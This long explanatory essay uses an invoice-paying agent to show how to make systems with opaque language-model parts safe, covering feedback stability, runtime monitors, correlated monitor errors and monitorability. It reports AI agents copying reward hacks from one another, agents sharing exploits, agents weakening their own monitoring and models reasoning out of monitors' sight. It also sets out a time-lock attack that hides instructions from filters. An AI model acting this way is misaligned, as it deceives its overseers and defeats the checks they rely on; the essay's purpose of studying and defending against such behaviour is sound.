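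When the controller is opaque, analysts can't read its process model in the code, as they could with ordinary software. With a language model, they can list the information it receives but can't tell how it interprets that information, so they have to assume that it may misread any of it.

Leveson and Thomas say that their four types are provably complete, but analysts who use them may still miss some dangerous contexts. They also report that STPA found more causes of accidents than older methods in every comparison, though they developed STPA and so are not neutral judges.

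### The small-gain theorem

STPA shows where the loops are but not whether a disturbance in one will die out or grow. A result from control theory can sometimes settle this from the components' external behavior. According to *Input–Output Stability* (Teel, Georgiou and colleagues, 2011), it needs "only rough information about the feedback components".

That information is each part's gain, the largest factor by which it can amplify a disturbance passing through it. In symbols, the gain of a part S is

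g(S) = sup ‖S(u)‖ / ‖u‖,

where u is any non-zero input, S(u) is the resulting output, ‖·‖ measures the total size of a signal over time, and "sup" means the least upper bound. A part is stable if its gain is finite. Two stable parts do not always make a stable loop. An amplifier and a room are both harmless, but a microphone placed too near the loudspeaker will make them howl.

The small-gain theorem states that a loop of two stable parts is stable if the product of their gains is below 1. The proof in LTH's *Input–output stability*, a set of lecture slides from the engineering faculty at Lund in Sweden, is short. Let r be a disturbance that enters at the first part, and e the whole input to that part, which consists of r and whatever comes back round the loop. Then e = r + S₂(S₁(e)), so

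‖e‖ ≤ ‖r‖ + g₁g₂‖e‖, and therefore ‖e‖ ≤ ‖r‖ / (1 − g₁g₂).

(Strictly, the proof measures the signals only up to some finite time, so that ‖e‖ is finite and the subtraction makes sense.)

Suppose the invoice agent forms a loop with a purchasing program. The agent pays this month's invoices, the program uses those payments to set the prices on next month's orders, and suppliers invoice at those prices. Let the agent's gain be 1.5, so £1 of overcharging leads to at most £1.50 of overpayment, perhaps because the agent also accepts the higher price on similar goods. Let the program's gain be 0.5, so £1 of overpayment adds at most 50p to next month's invoices.

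The product is 0.75, so a single overcharge of £100 can add at most £75 to the next month's invoices, £56.25 to those of the month after, and so on. The total overcharge cannot exceed £100 / (1 − 0.75) = £400. The agent's overpayments can be 1.5 times that, up to £600 in all. The payment check would not catch the later overpayments, because the orders have risen along with the invoices.

If the program's gain were 0.8, the product would be 1.2 and the theorem would guarantee nothing. In the worst case, the overcharge would grow by a fifth every month and reach about £890 after a year. But it might not grow at all, because a gain describes a part's worst case and the two worst cases may never coincide. For example, the agent might overpay by half only for new suppliers, while the program might follow past payments only for established ones. The theorem's condition can be much stricter than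 necessary. The LTH slides give an example of a loop that is stable for any feedback strength of zero or above, but the theorem proves this only for strengths below one half.

Requiring the product of the gains around a loop to stay below 1 is hard to improve on when engineers know only a part's gain. For linear systems, LibreTexts' *Appendix* on robust stability shows that if the limits on the gains allow a product above 1, some part within its limit would make the loop unstable. To rule that part out, engineers need to know more about the component than its gain, and with an opaque model they usually don't.

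### Why a language model has no obvious gain

Applying the theorem to a language model first requires a way to measure the size of a change in text, which is difficult to choose. "Pay this invoice now" and "Pay this invoice not" differ by one letter. If size means the number of changed letters, the model's gain is enormous, as it should be, because the two messages should have very different effects. Measuring changes in meaning would be better, but the obvious tool for that is another language model.

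The definition also requires zero deviation when there is no disturbance. A model sometimes misreads an ordinary invoice, so its output deviates without a disturbance, and no finite gain describes the model. Engineers can allow for a fixed amount of such error, but they would have to know the amount.

Testing doesn't help much either. The gain is the largest ratio over all possible inputs, so tests can only show that the gain is at least as large as the largest ratio seen so far. Even if a thousand test invoices never produce an amplification above 1.5, the next one might.

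The theorem is still useful for designing the rest of the loop. If the purchasing program took its prices from signed contracts and ignored past payments, its gain would be zero. The agent's overpayments would then not affect the next month's invoices, however badly the agent behaved. A company that cannot bound the gain of its model can often cut the path that returns the model's output as input, or put a part with a known, very small gain in that path.

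### Models that change the data they learn from

Some feedback loops extend outside the company. Suppose the company retrains a model every year to estimate a fair price for each type of delivery, and suppliers learn to charge close to the most the model accepts. The model is then trained on prices it helped to set. Perdomo and colleagues named this situation in *Performative Prediction* (2020) and worked out when repeated retraining converges on a stable model.

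Let θ be the model's adjustable numbers and D(θ) the distribution of data that arises when people use that model. Retraining replaces θ with the values that give the lowest average loss (the measure of error) on D(θ). A model is performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged, which means that it is already the best model for the data it brings about. The condition for reaching such a model involves three quantities:

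- ε, the sensitivity, is how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model.
- γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. It must be above zero, a property called strong convexity.
- β is the smoothness, a limit on how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the model change.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to it by at most εβ/γ. This factor has the same role as the product of gains in the small-gain theorem. A change in the model changes the data, which in turn changes the next model, and retraining converges if the change gets smaller each round.

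In the simplest case, the model's estimate is just the average of last year's prices. With half the squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 1, so the condition is ε < 1. Suppose the average price each year is £60 plus 0.4 times the current estimate. An estimate that starts at £150 moves to £120, £108 and £103.20, approaching £100. If suppliers instead raised prices by £1.20 for every extra £1 on the estimate, any gap between the estimate and the balance point would grow by a fifth each year.

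Convergence only means that retraining has stopped changing the model. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model from an optimal one, which has the lowest loss after accounting for its own effect on the data, and give conditions under which the two are close. Neither stability nor optimality guarantees a good price. In the example, the final estimate of £100 is perfectly accurate, but suppliers' response to the estimate accounts for £40 of it.

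*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the convergence guarantee no longer holds if any of the three assumptions fails. The loss of a large neural network is not convex, so the theorem does not cover a company that retrains its language model on its own payment records. The theorem could cover a small pricing model like the one in the example, but someone would still have to estimate ε by finding out how suppliers respond when the model changes.

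### Building legible systems from opaque parts

Engineers can also choose the loops and connections from the start. In notes from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Eric Drexler proposes replacing the single agent that plans and acts by itself with an "open agency". Some models propose plans, other models criticise them, people use the criticisms to choose a plan, and further systems carry it out in small steps with fixed budgets and deadlines. In an essay on controlling AI motivations, Carlsmith summarises the idea as "building more transparent agents out of still-black-box ML components".

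The transparency comes from the interfaces. Nobody can read a plan in a model's activations, but a plan that one model passes to another has to be in a form the second can use, and people can often read it too. Drexler adds that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. Another attraction, according to *Role Architectures*, is that a model with a specific role, designated inputs and a fixed set of actions only has to behave well in that role, which is a much lower standard than behaving well in all circumstances.

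An invoice system on this pattern might have one model that turns an email into a form with a supplier number, a sum and an order number. A second model would compare the form with the original invoice, without access to the first model's comments. Ordinary code would then check the form against the order and send the payment. If £4,000 became £40,000, the company could use the forms to find where the error happened, but it still wouldn't know why the model misread the figure.

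The narrower the interface between two models, the more of what passes through it people can understand. A form with three numbers leaves little room for anything unexpected. If the first model can also write a free-text note to the second, the note can include a persuasive sentence from a fraudulent email. It could also contain a message whose meaning human readers miss.

Separating a system into parts adds time and expense with every extra model, and information gets lost when one part passes another only a summary. A commenter on *decomposing agency capabilities without desires* expects interchangeable parts to work less well than parts that have adapted to each other, and cites bureaucracies as evidence, but doesn't estimate how large the difference is. CaMeL is a small example of the same trade-off, because its policy checks stop it from completing many ordinary tasks. Drexler accepts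 that a single agent may be efficient and unproblematic for narrow tasks such as driving a car. These tasks probably include paying a routine invoice, but not settling a dispute over a year of late deliveries.

Drexler also claims that such a system is easier to redirect than a single agent, because it receives its goals as prompts. A reply in the discussion of *the open agency model* points out that corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies all consist of many parts and can be very hard to change. This objection seems right. Dividing a system into roles guarantees little until someone has examined what the parts can communicate to one another and what they learn from doing so.

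### Cheating that spreads between agents

The best evidence that connections change the behaviour of AI agents comes from experiments at Harvard Business School. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The 17 preregistered experiments involved about 20,000 agents, counting each agent once per round.

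Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade agents from tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Honest agents either submitted correct code and failed, or reported the error in the test. Others cheated, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

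When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file that showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. The software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33% cheated. In a further experiment, Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team members whose instructions left it out.

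Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These figures come from live teams, where the agents who saw a cheat may also have had problems that were easier to cheat on. Vaid ruled this out in later experiments by planting the same cheat and changing one thing at a time. Showing agents one accepted cheat instead of none raised the share who cheated from 44% to 96% for the main model, from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% for a third model.

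Cheating spread even when an AI reviewer checked the code. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat on file copied it, even though it was nearly always labeled "rejected". Agents may treat the acceptance of an earlier cheat as permission, and they often cited acceptance in their reasoning. They may also copy a cheat because, even when rejected, it shows them code that passes the faulty test, which no honest solution does. The label experiments suggest that both effects matter.

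Warnings worked well if they came early. In one experiment without labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater. That number fell to 12 when an honest teammate had also posted a warning in the team chat, and to 2 after two warnings. But when the file already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the final share of cheaters was 12%.

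This result may not hold generally, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and the first 14 experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating also carried over to new problems less reliably than the headline figure suggests. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

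Still, the experiments show that testing an agent alone can be badly misleading about how it will behave alongside other agents. Suppose ten copies of the invoice agent share a log of completed payments. The payment rule wrongly blocks invoices with a delivery charge, because the charge is not on the order. One copy gets such an invoice through by entering the charge as an extra box of paper, and the software marks it "paid". The other nine can now see in the log a method that works and seems to be approved. A test of one copy with an empty log would probably have found no problem.

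It is less clear how much this happened among the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Many of them used exploits that other agents had posted on a shared message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The agents that read the messages may therefore have been the ones most inclined to act on them anyway. Vaid removed this doubt by planting the cheats.

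### Delays, limits, buffers and separation

A company can loosen the coupling in its invoice system in several ways, such as holding every payment for a set time before sending it. Suppose the agent starts making r wrong payments an hour, someone notices after T hours, and the hold lasts D hours. Then r × (T − D) wrong payments leave the company, or none if T is less than D. At 50 wrong payments an hour, a fault that someone notices after six hours lets 300 through without a hold, and none with a hold of one eight-hour working day. If it takes three working days to notice, the same hold still lets 800 through. A delay therefore helps little unless a person or another program checks the payments while they wait.

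The delay should apply to actions, not information. Leveson and Thomas list late feedback among the causes of unsafe control, because it leaves the controller with wrong information. If the ledger recorded a payment only when the money left the next day, the agent could see the invoice as unpaid and request the payment again. The software should deduct the sum from the open order as soon as it approves the request.

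A rate limit caps how much the agent can do in a given time. An overall cap cannot be much lower than the normal 400 payments a day without creating a backlog, so it can stop a sudden surge of payments but not a steady stream of ordinary-looking mistakes. Narrower limits catch more mistakes. For example, few suppliers need more than two payments in a day, and a daily limit of two per supplier would catch an agent that kept retrying the same invoice.

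Buffers limit the damage from a failure while people work out what has happened. The company could give the agent a separate bank account and top it up each morning to cover a normal day's payments. If that amount is £400,000, an attacker who controlled the agent could spend no more than that before the next top-up, even with £2 million in open orders. A person has to approve each top-up, because an automatic one could refill the account while the attacker still controlled the agent.

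Separation limits how far a fault can spread. Four copies of the agent could each handle a quarter of the suppliers, with no shared memory, so that a misleading note in one copy's log would affect only that quarter. A less drastic option is for the copies to share fewer records. If six agents see each cheat and three in ten of them copy it, each cheat leads to 1.8 more on average and the cheating spreads. If only two agents see it, the average is 0.6 and the cheating tends to die out. Vaid suggests labelling work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might also help, though nobody has tested that. All four copies run on the same model, so separation does not protect against faults they inherit from it.

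Looser coupling also eases a dilemma that Perrow found in dangerous systems. Tightly coupled systems need central control because there is no time to consult, but complex systems need decisions from the people closest to the work, who are the first to notice something odd. If payments wait a day, a clerk who notices something odd can stop one payment and ask about it, without needing the authority or nerve to shut down the whole system.

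Loosening the coupling makes the system less efficient. Suppliers get their money a day later, the company may miss some discounts for early payment, and the separate copies cannot learn from one another's good solutions. Managers will be tempted to add a route for urgent invoices that skips the hold. That would restore the tight coupling for the payments that need the delay most, because fraudsters often claim their invoices are urgent.

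## Monitoring during operation and falling back to something simpler

A program that checks payments during a one-day hold is a simple runtime monitor. Aviation has some of the best examples of such monitors, because aircraft sometimes need corrections faster than any person can make them.

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A monitor called Auto GCAS detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled the jet up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It did not need to determine why the pilot had stopped flying. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the rescue to introduce a family of designs that work the same way whether a person, an ordinary autopilot or a neural network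 is flying.

### A capable controller and a simple one

The best-known of these designs is the Simplex architecture. It combines an advanced controller, which performs well but is unverified, with a less capable baseline controller that is simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the system safe. A decision module passes on the advanced controller's commands unless they would lead to danger, in which case it gives control to the baseline controller. In the traditional version, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it, engineers certify the decision module and the baseline controller in advance.

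The hard part is deciding when to switch. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles an hour. The car is still in an allowed state because it has not hit anything, but no driver could prevent the crash. A state is safe only if the baseline controller can keep the system in allowed states from then on.

For a car with speed v, distance d from the wall and maximum braking a, the condition is

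v² ≤ 2ad.

At 20 metres a second, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop. If the decision module checks twice a second, the car can travel another 10 metres between checks, so the module has to switch while the wall is still at least 35 metres away. If it switched only when the car was 10 metres away, the car would hit the wall even if the fallback controller were perfect.

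The safety proof covers the baseline controller and the decision module but not the advanced controller, so engineers can replace the advanced controller without repeating the proof. Containment has the same advantage, but the payment software only has to reject a request to keep the money where it is. An aircraft's safety system needs its own manoeuvre because the aircraft has to keep moving.

Engineers also have to decide when the advanced controller gets control back. Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot as soon as the danger has passed, which makes sense if the pilot has regained consciousness. Other systems stay with the simpler controller until a person switches them back. This would suit the invoice agent better, because an agent that has treated a fraudulent email as genuine will probably do so again if it regains control right away.

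### Checking the backup plan instead of the backup controller

It can be very difficult to prove that a baseline controller is safe, especially for a group of fast aircraft that have to avoid one another. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed the need for this proof. In their design, both controllers can be opaque, and the decision module checks each backup plan just before the system might need it. Each step works as follows:

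1. The advanced controller proposes the next command.
2. The baseline controller proposes a complete plan that begins with this command and ends somewhere safe, such as a drone's landing site.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. It accepts the plan only if every state along the way is allowed and the system can repeat the last command forever without leaving the allowed states.
4. If the module accepts the plan, it stores it and carries out the first command. If the plan fails, or the simulation takes too long, the module continues with the plan it stored earlier.

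If the system starts with a safe plan and the module accepts only safe plans, the system stays in allowed states forever, whatever the two controllers propose. The proof is by induction, since each step either continues a safe plan or replaces it with another safe plan.

A module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which states that the advanced controller stays in control the whole time if it never proposes a command from which recovery is impossible and the other two parts find and accept a safe plan whenever one exists.

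The design was tested in simulations where neural networks flew F-16s across a circle. Two aircraft collided when the networks flew without the decision module. With it, 15 aircraft stayed 1,500 feet apart and flew a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

Engineers can use the same kind of filter, called a shield, in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. A robot learning to walk near a staircase may try any movement, but the shield replaces any step that would take it over the edge. The alternative is to subtract reward for dangerous steps. Hobbs and colleagues note that the right penalty is hard to choose, and that a penalty doesn't guarantee that the robot will be safe in use. How to include a shield in training is still an open question. A robot that has always had one may never learn to avoid the stairs, and then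 its owners could not safely remove the shield.

### When there is no safe state to fall back to

Both versions of Simplex need a model that predicts what the system will do next, and a state in which the system can safely remain. For vehicles, physics provides the model, and a safe state is usually easy to find. A car can pull over and stop, a drone can land, and a group of aeroplanes can fly in separate circles until someone intervenes.

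Much office work has neither a simple, safe fallback nor equations that predict what an action will do. Suppose a monitor stops an agent halfway through moving supplier records from an old database to a new one, leaving some suppliers in both databases and some in neither. No simple program can fix this. If an agent is negotiating a price by email, no equation predicts how the supplier will react to a sentence, and saying nothing may lose the contract.

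Paying invoices is an easier case. Hobbs and colleagues mention the "circuit breakers" that halt trading on US stock exchanges when the S&P 500 index falls past certain levels. These work without a theory of why prices are falling. Similarly, if the agent requests, for instance, twice the normal daily total, the company could halt payments and send the invoices to the accounts department.

This halt prevents wrong payments, but it is a safe state only for a while because the company still has to pay its debts on time. If 400 invoices arrive each day and the clerks can process 100, the backlog grows by 300 a day. The company can rely on the clerks for all invoices for a few days, or indefinitely if they handle only the small share that is doubtful.

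The clerks may also be less ready than the company thinks. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of backup systems in aviation, describes a part in the Boeing 737's rudder control that served mainly as a backup for another part. US regulators complained in 1995 that it was used so rarely that it could break unnoticed, leaving the aircraft one failure from disaster. Clerks who have not processed an invoice for two years may have forgotten the procedure or lost their access to the bank. The company could avoid this by sending them a few ordinary invoices every week.

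The decision module is harder to replace than the fallback. For the car, an inequality determines when to switch. The payment rule is a similar formula, and it stops every wrong payment it describes. Nobody has a formula for the remaining errors, such as full payment for a partial delivery that the warehouse recorded wrongly. Catching them takes judgement, so the monitor will probably be another language model.

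Simplex avoids having to trust an opaque checker by keeping the decision module simple enough to verify, but using a language model as the checker brings that problem back. The company can at least prevent the agent from changing the monitor's settings. This is a sensible precaution because OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring.

### A thousand alarms a year

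Suppose the company has a monitor that reads each invoice together with the delivery record and the supplier's recent emails. It flags 95% of wrong payments, but also 1% of correct ones. Earlier, the payment rule left 100 wrong payments a year among 100,000. The monitor would flag 95 of these, along with 999 correct payments. If the clerks handled every alarm correctly, five wrong payments would go out, which is within the company's limit of ten.

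Now suppose the company improves the agent until only 10 payments in 100,000 are wrong, a tenth as many as before. The monitor flags nine or ten of them, along with about 1,000 correct payments. It raises almost as many alarms as before, but fewer than one in a hundred is now for a wrong payment.

In general, if a share p of payments are wrong, and the monitor flags a share D of the wrong ones and F of the correct ones, then

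share of alarms that are real = Dp / (Dp + F(1 − p)).

When p is very small, nearly all the alarms come from correct payments, because correct payments far outnumber wrong ones. Raising D from 95% to 100% would catch one more wrong payment every two years. For half the alarms to be real, the company would have to reduce F from 1% to about one in 10,000.

A thousand alarms a year is not many for a company this size. That is four per working day, and at ten minutes each they would take a clerk about 170 hours. The bigger problem is that the clerk would see a real case only about once every five weeks, after around a hundred false alarms, and would probably begin to approve payments out of habit. If the clerk approved a fifth of the real cases by mistake, the share of wrong payments stopped would fall from 95% to 76%. With the original 100 wrong payments a year, 24 would go out instead of five,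 and the company would be over its limit again.

A second monitor could examine only the flagged payments. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, the clerk's yearly alarms would fall to about nine real ones and ten false ones, or one alarm every two or three weeks. But the two monitors together would catch 90% of wrong payments instead of 95%.

AI companies have also begun to monitor in several stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes, which read a model's internal activations, then a model that reviews the agent's work, an agent that investigates, an automated investigation, and finally people. How well such stages work together depends heavily on whether they make the same mistakes.

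### Monitors that fail together

The company could instead catch more wrong payments by using two monitors and stopping a payment if either one flags it. If each monitor misses 5% of wrong payments and their misses are independent, a wrong payment gets past both 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. With 100 wrong payments a year, one would get past both about every four years.

If the second monitor misses half of what the first one misses, together they miss 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%, and five wrong payments would get through every two years. That is half as many as with the first monitor alone, but multiplying the two monitors' miss rates would underestimate the number by a factor of ten. Requiring only one flag also increases the false alarms, to almost 2,000 a year if the two monitors' false alarms are independent.

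A failure of several safeguards together for the same reason is a common-cause failure. Downer gives several examples from aerospace. The guidance computer on the first Ariane 5 rocket shut down in 1996 when its software produced a number too large for it to handle. A backup computer took over, but it was identical, so it shut down a few milliseconds later for the same reason, and the rocket broke apart. In 1982, a Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean after flying through volcanic ash. Engineers had considered this so unlikely that pilots learned to treat such a reading as a faulty instrument. (The engines restarted once the aircraft had descended out of the ash.)

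Ariane's engineers could have avoided that failure by using two different programs. To get such programs, several teams write the same software independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written this way also fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple missile defence problem, working separately from the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test inputs. Most versions failed very rarely, but two or more failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs were harder to handle, and different programmers made mistakes on the same ones.

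Language models have more in common than those students did. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, discussed below, suggests this may be because they learn from much of the same internet text, go through similar training on human feedback and have similar architectures. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key probably don't explain all of this, but they may explain part of it, since accurate models would be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

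Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied something closer to monitoring. They had models judge which of two answers was better, and measured how much independent evidence a group of judges provides. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Their main group had ten judges, made from five small models with two kinds of prompt each. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten provided about as much independent evidence as 3.5 judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and provided only as much independent evidence as 1.4 judges.

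In the invoice example, if the second monitor misses half of what the first misses, the correlation between their misses is about 0.47. A company using two leading models should therefore expect roughly the result of the pessimistic calculation, if spotting wrong payments is similar to comparing answers.

A monitor that makes different mistakes from the others is not much use if it also makes many more of them. When Hossain and colleagues added five of the small models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% that the three leading models achieved by themselves.

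*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies on 568 questions. These correlations probably overstate the problem. Good forecasters are all surprised by the same unlikely events, so their errors would be correlated even if they reasoned independently.

Using a different kind of AI may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Passing cases from one kind of judge to the other therefore helped little. The paper could not determine the cause, which might include disagreement among the human raters whose scores served as the standard.

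Despite this evidence, monitors often come from the same source as the agents they watch. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) says that AI monitors are now the main form of oversight for agents inside AI companies, and that developers often build them from their own internal models. For the invoice agent, the most useful second check is probably one that doesn't use a language model, such as a warehouse worker who counts the boxes. The worker hasn't read the fraudulent email, so its wording can't mislead them.

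### What a monitor can observe, and for how long

A monitor's ability to catch problems also depends on the information it receives. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published in December, warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

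In May 2026, the institute had published a longer study, *Loss of Oversight*, in which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues found more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. They drew on the research literature and on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, charities and universities. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems but depend on features that future systems may lack. The main judgements of *Loss of Oversight*, applied to the invoice agent, are as follows.

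| Signal | What it could show | How durable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Which payments the agent requests and which files it opens | A lasting minimum, but not enough when harmful actions look ordinary |
| Chain of thought | Why the agent accepted a higher price | The most informative signal now, but under significant pressure |
| Internal activations | Signs of a problem that the agent's text and actions do not reveal | Simple methods are coming into use, but advanced ones are immature |
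| Memory and messages | What the agent recorded about a supplier or told another agent | Readable only while agents store and exchange text |

A payment to the wrong supplier looks the same in an action log whether the agent misread a name or followed instructions in a fraudulent email. The agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes as it works, may show which happened. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2026 conference paper, found that monitors given this text did better in practical settings than monitors given only the agent's actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

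A model's written reasoning is useful for monitoring partly because models have needed to write it out to solve hard problems, but they need to do so less and less. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's latest tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing any working. The previous best among the models tested was about six minutes. Competition maths differs from checking invoices, but few invoices take a clerk 40 minutes, so a model this capable could perhaps decide most payments without writing down a reason.

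In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude from these tests that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. OpenAI's researchers reached a similar view of their own models in November. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better basic training improved models' ability to reason without writing, and that reinforcement learning could increase their control over what they write. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

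The decline in monitorability may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning text is informative about its final output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because earlier training had compressed it, and monitoring improved for all three. The reward does not come from a monitor, so the model has no direct incentive to write reasoning that a monitor would rate highly. It is less clear whether the method would work on the largest models.

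Design changes could do more damage than gradual trends. Experts in the AISI study disagreed about whether developers will move to models that reason entirely in their internal activations, with no readable text. Taylor's (2026) summary of *Loss of Oversight* also mentions models that store their memories as lists of numbers, or that keep adjusting their weights between tasks. A company that buys its agent from a vendor has little control over these changes, but it can avoid relying on a signal that the next version of the model may not provide. For example, a rule that holds any payment above last month's price needs only the amount, so it would still work if the chain of thought disappeared.

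### Harmful behaviour that no fast filter can detect

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some models have harmful behaviour that no efficient filter outside the model can catch, even if the filter can read every word. Its main theorem is about filters that read each prompt and decide whether to pass it to the model.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message that anyone can recover, but only after a set amount of computation. One version starts with a number and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by N, the product of two large secret primes. Someone who knows the primes can use a shortcut to get the answer quickly. As far as anyone knows, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help.

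The attack then works as follows:

1. An ordinary email can be worded in many ways. A program that writes such emails uses random numbers to choose among them, for instance between "please find attached" and "I attach".
2. The attacker locks a harmful instruction in a puzzle and uses the puzzle in place of the random numbers. The result reads like an ordinary email.
3. The model works backwards from the wording to the puzzle, solves it and follows the instruction.
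4. A filter that runs much faster than the model does not have time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot distinguish this email from an innocent one.

More exactly, for any source of innocent prompts with enough variety, there is a model M′ and an attacker, about as fast as that source, whose prompts can make M′ produce harmful outputs. No filter significantly faster than M′ can tell these prompts from innocent ones. The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist and that the filter must let nearly all innocent prompts through.

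Ball and colleagues also prove a version of this result for filters that read the model's answers. For any model, there is a second model that runs about as fast, and a definition of harm under which the second model's outputs are harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's outputs. This holds even if the filter can run for longer than the model.

These theorems show that such models exist, but they don't show that any model in use is one of them. M′ has to look for puzzles hidden in the wording of its prompts, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces this behavior. Ball and colleagues admit that their model may be contrived, but reply that security flaws often look contrived until someone exploits them. They cite a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, in which an attacker stole more than $60 million through a weakness that people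 had regarded as a theoretical curiosity.

Their broader conclusion, that filters outside the model cannot make AI safe, goes further than the theorems, which rule out a fast prompt filter that works for every possible model. A company that relies on a fast prompt filter therefore has to give some reason to think its own model is not like M′, and the filter can't provide that reason.

The theorem about prompts doesn't cover a filter as powerful as the model, and many real monitors are that powerful. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one leading AI agent to monitor another. Ball and colleagues argue that someone would have to make such a filter trustworthy, and that a company with a trustworthy model that powerful could use it to do the work instead. This is a reasonable objection to relying on the filter alone, but a company might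 still pay for two imperfect models because they catch more errors together than either does alone, even if their shared errors make the gain smaller than it looks.

The problem mostly does not arise in narrow uses. Ball and colleagues themselves note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. For example, even if a puzzle hidden in an email made the agent request an arbitrary payment, the request would still have to pass the payment rule's check. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, counts the theorem among the fundamental limits of monitoring but accepts that people can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions.

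The theorem is more worrying for a monitor that has to judge free text, such as the agent's messages to the accounts department. Even there, missing information is probably a more common problem than cryptography. If staff have entered a fraudster's bank details in the supplier register, no amount of computation on the payment request will reveal the fraud. A clerk could discover it by calling the supplier on the number in the original contract.

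## What testing from the outside can show

The company in the running example can tolerate one wrong payment in 10,000, and it needs its monitor to flag about 95% of the wrong payments that get past the payment rule. Since nobody can explain the model, someone has to measure figures like these by running the system many times and counting its mistakes.

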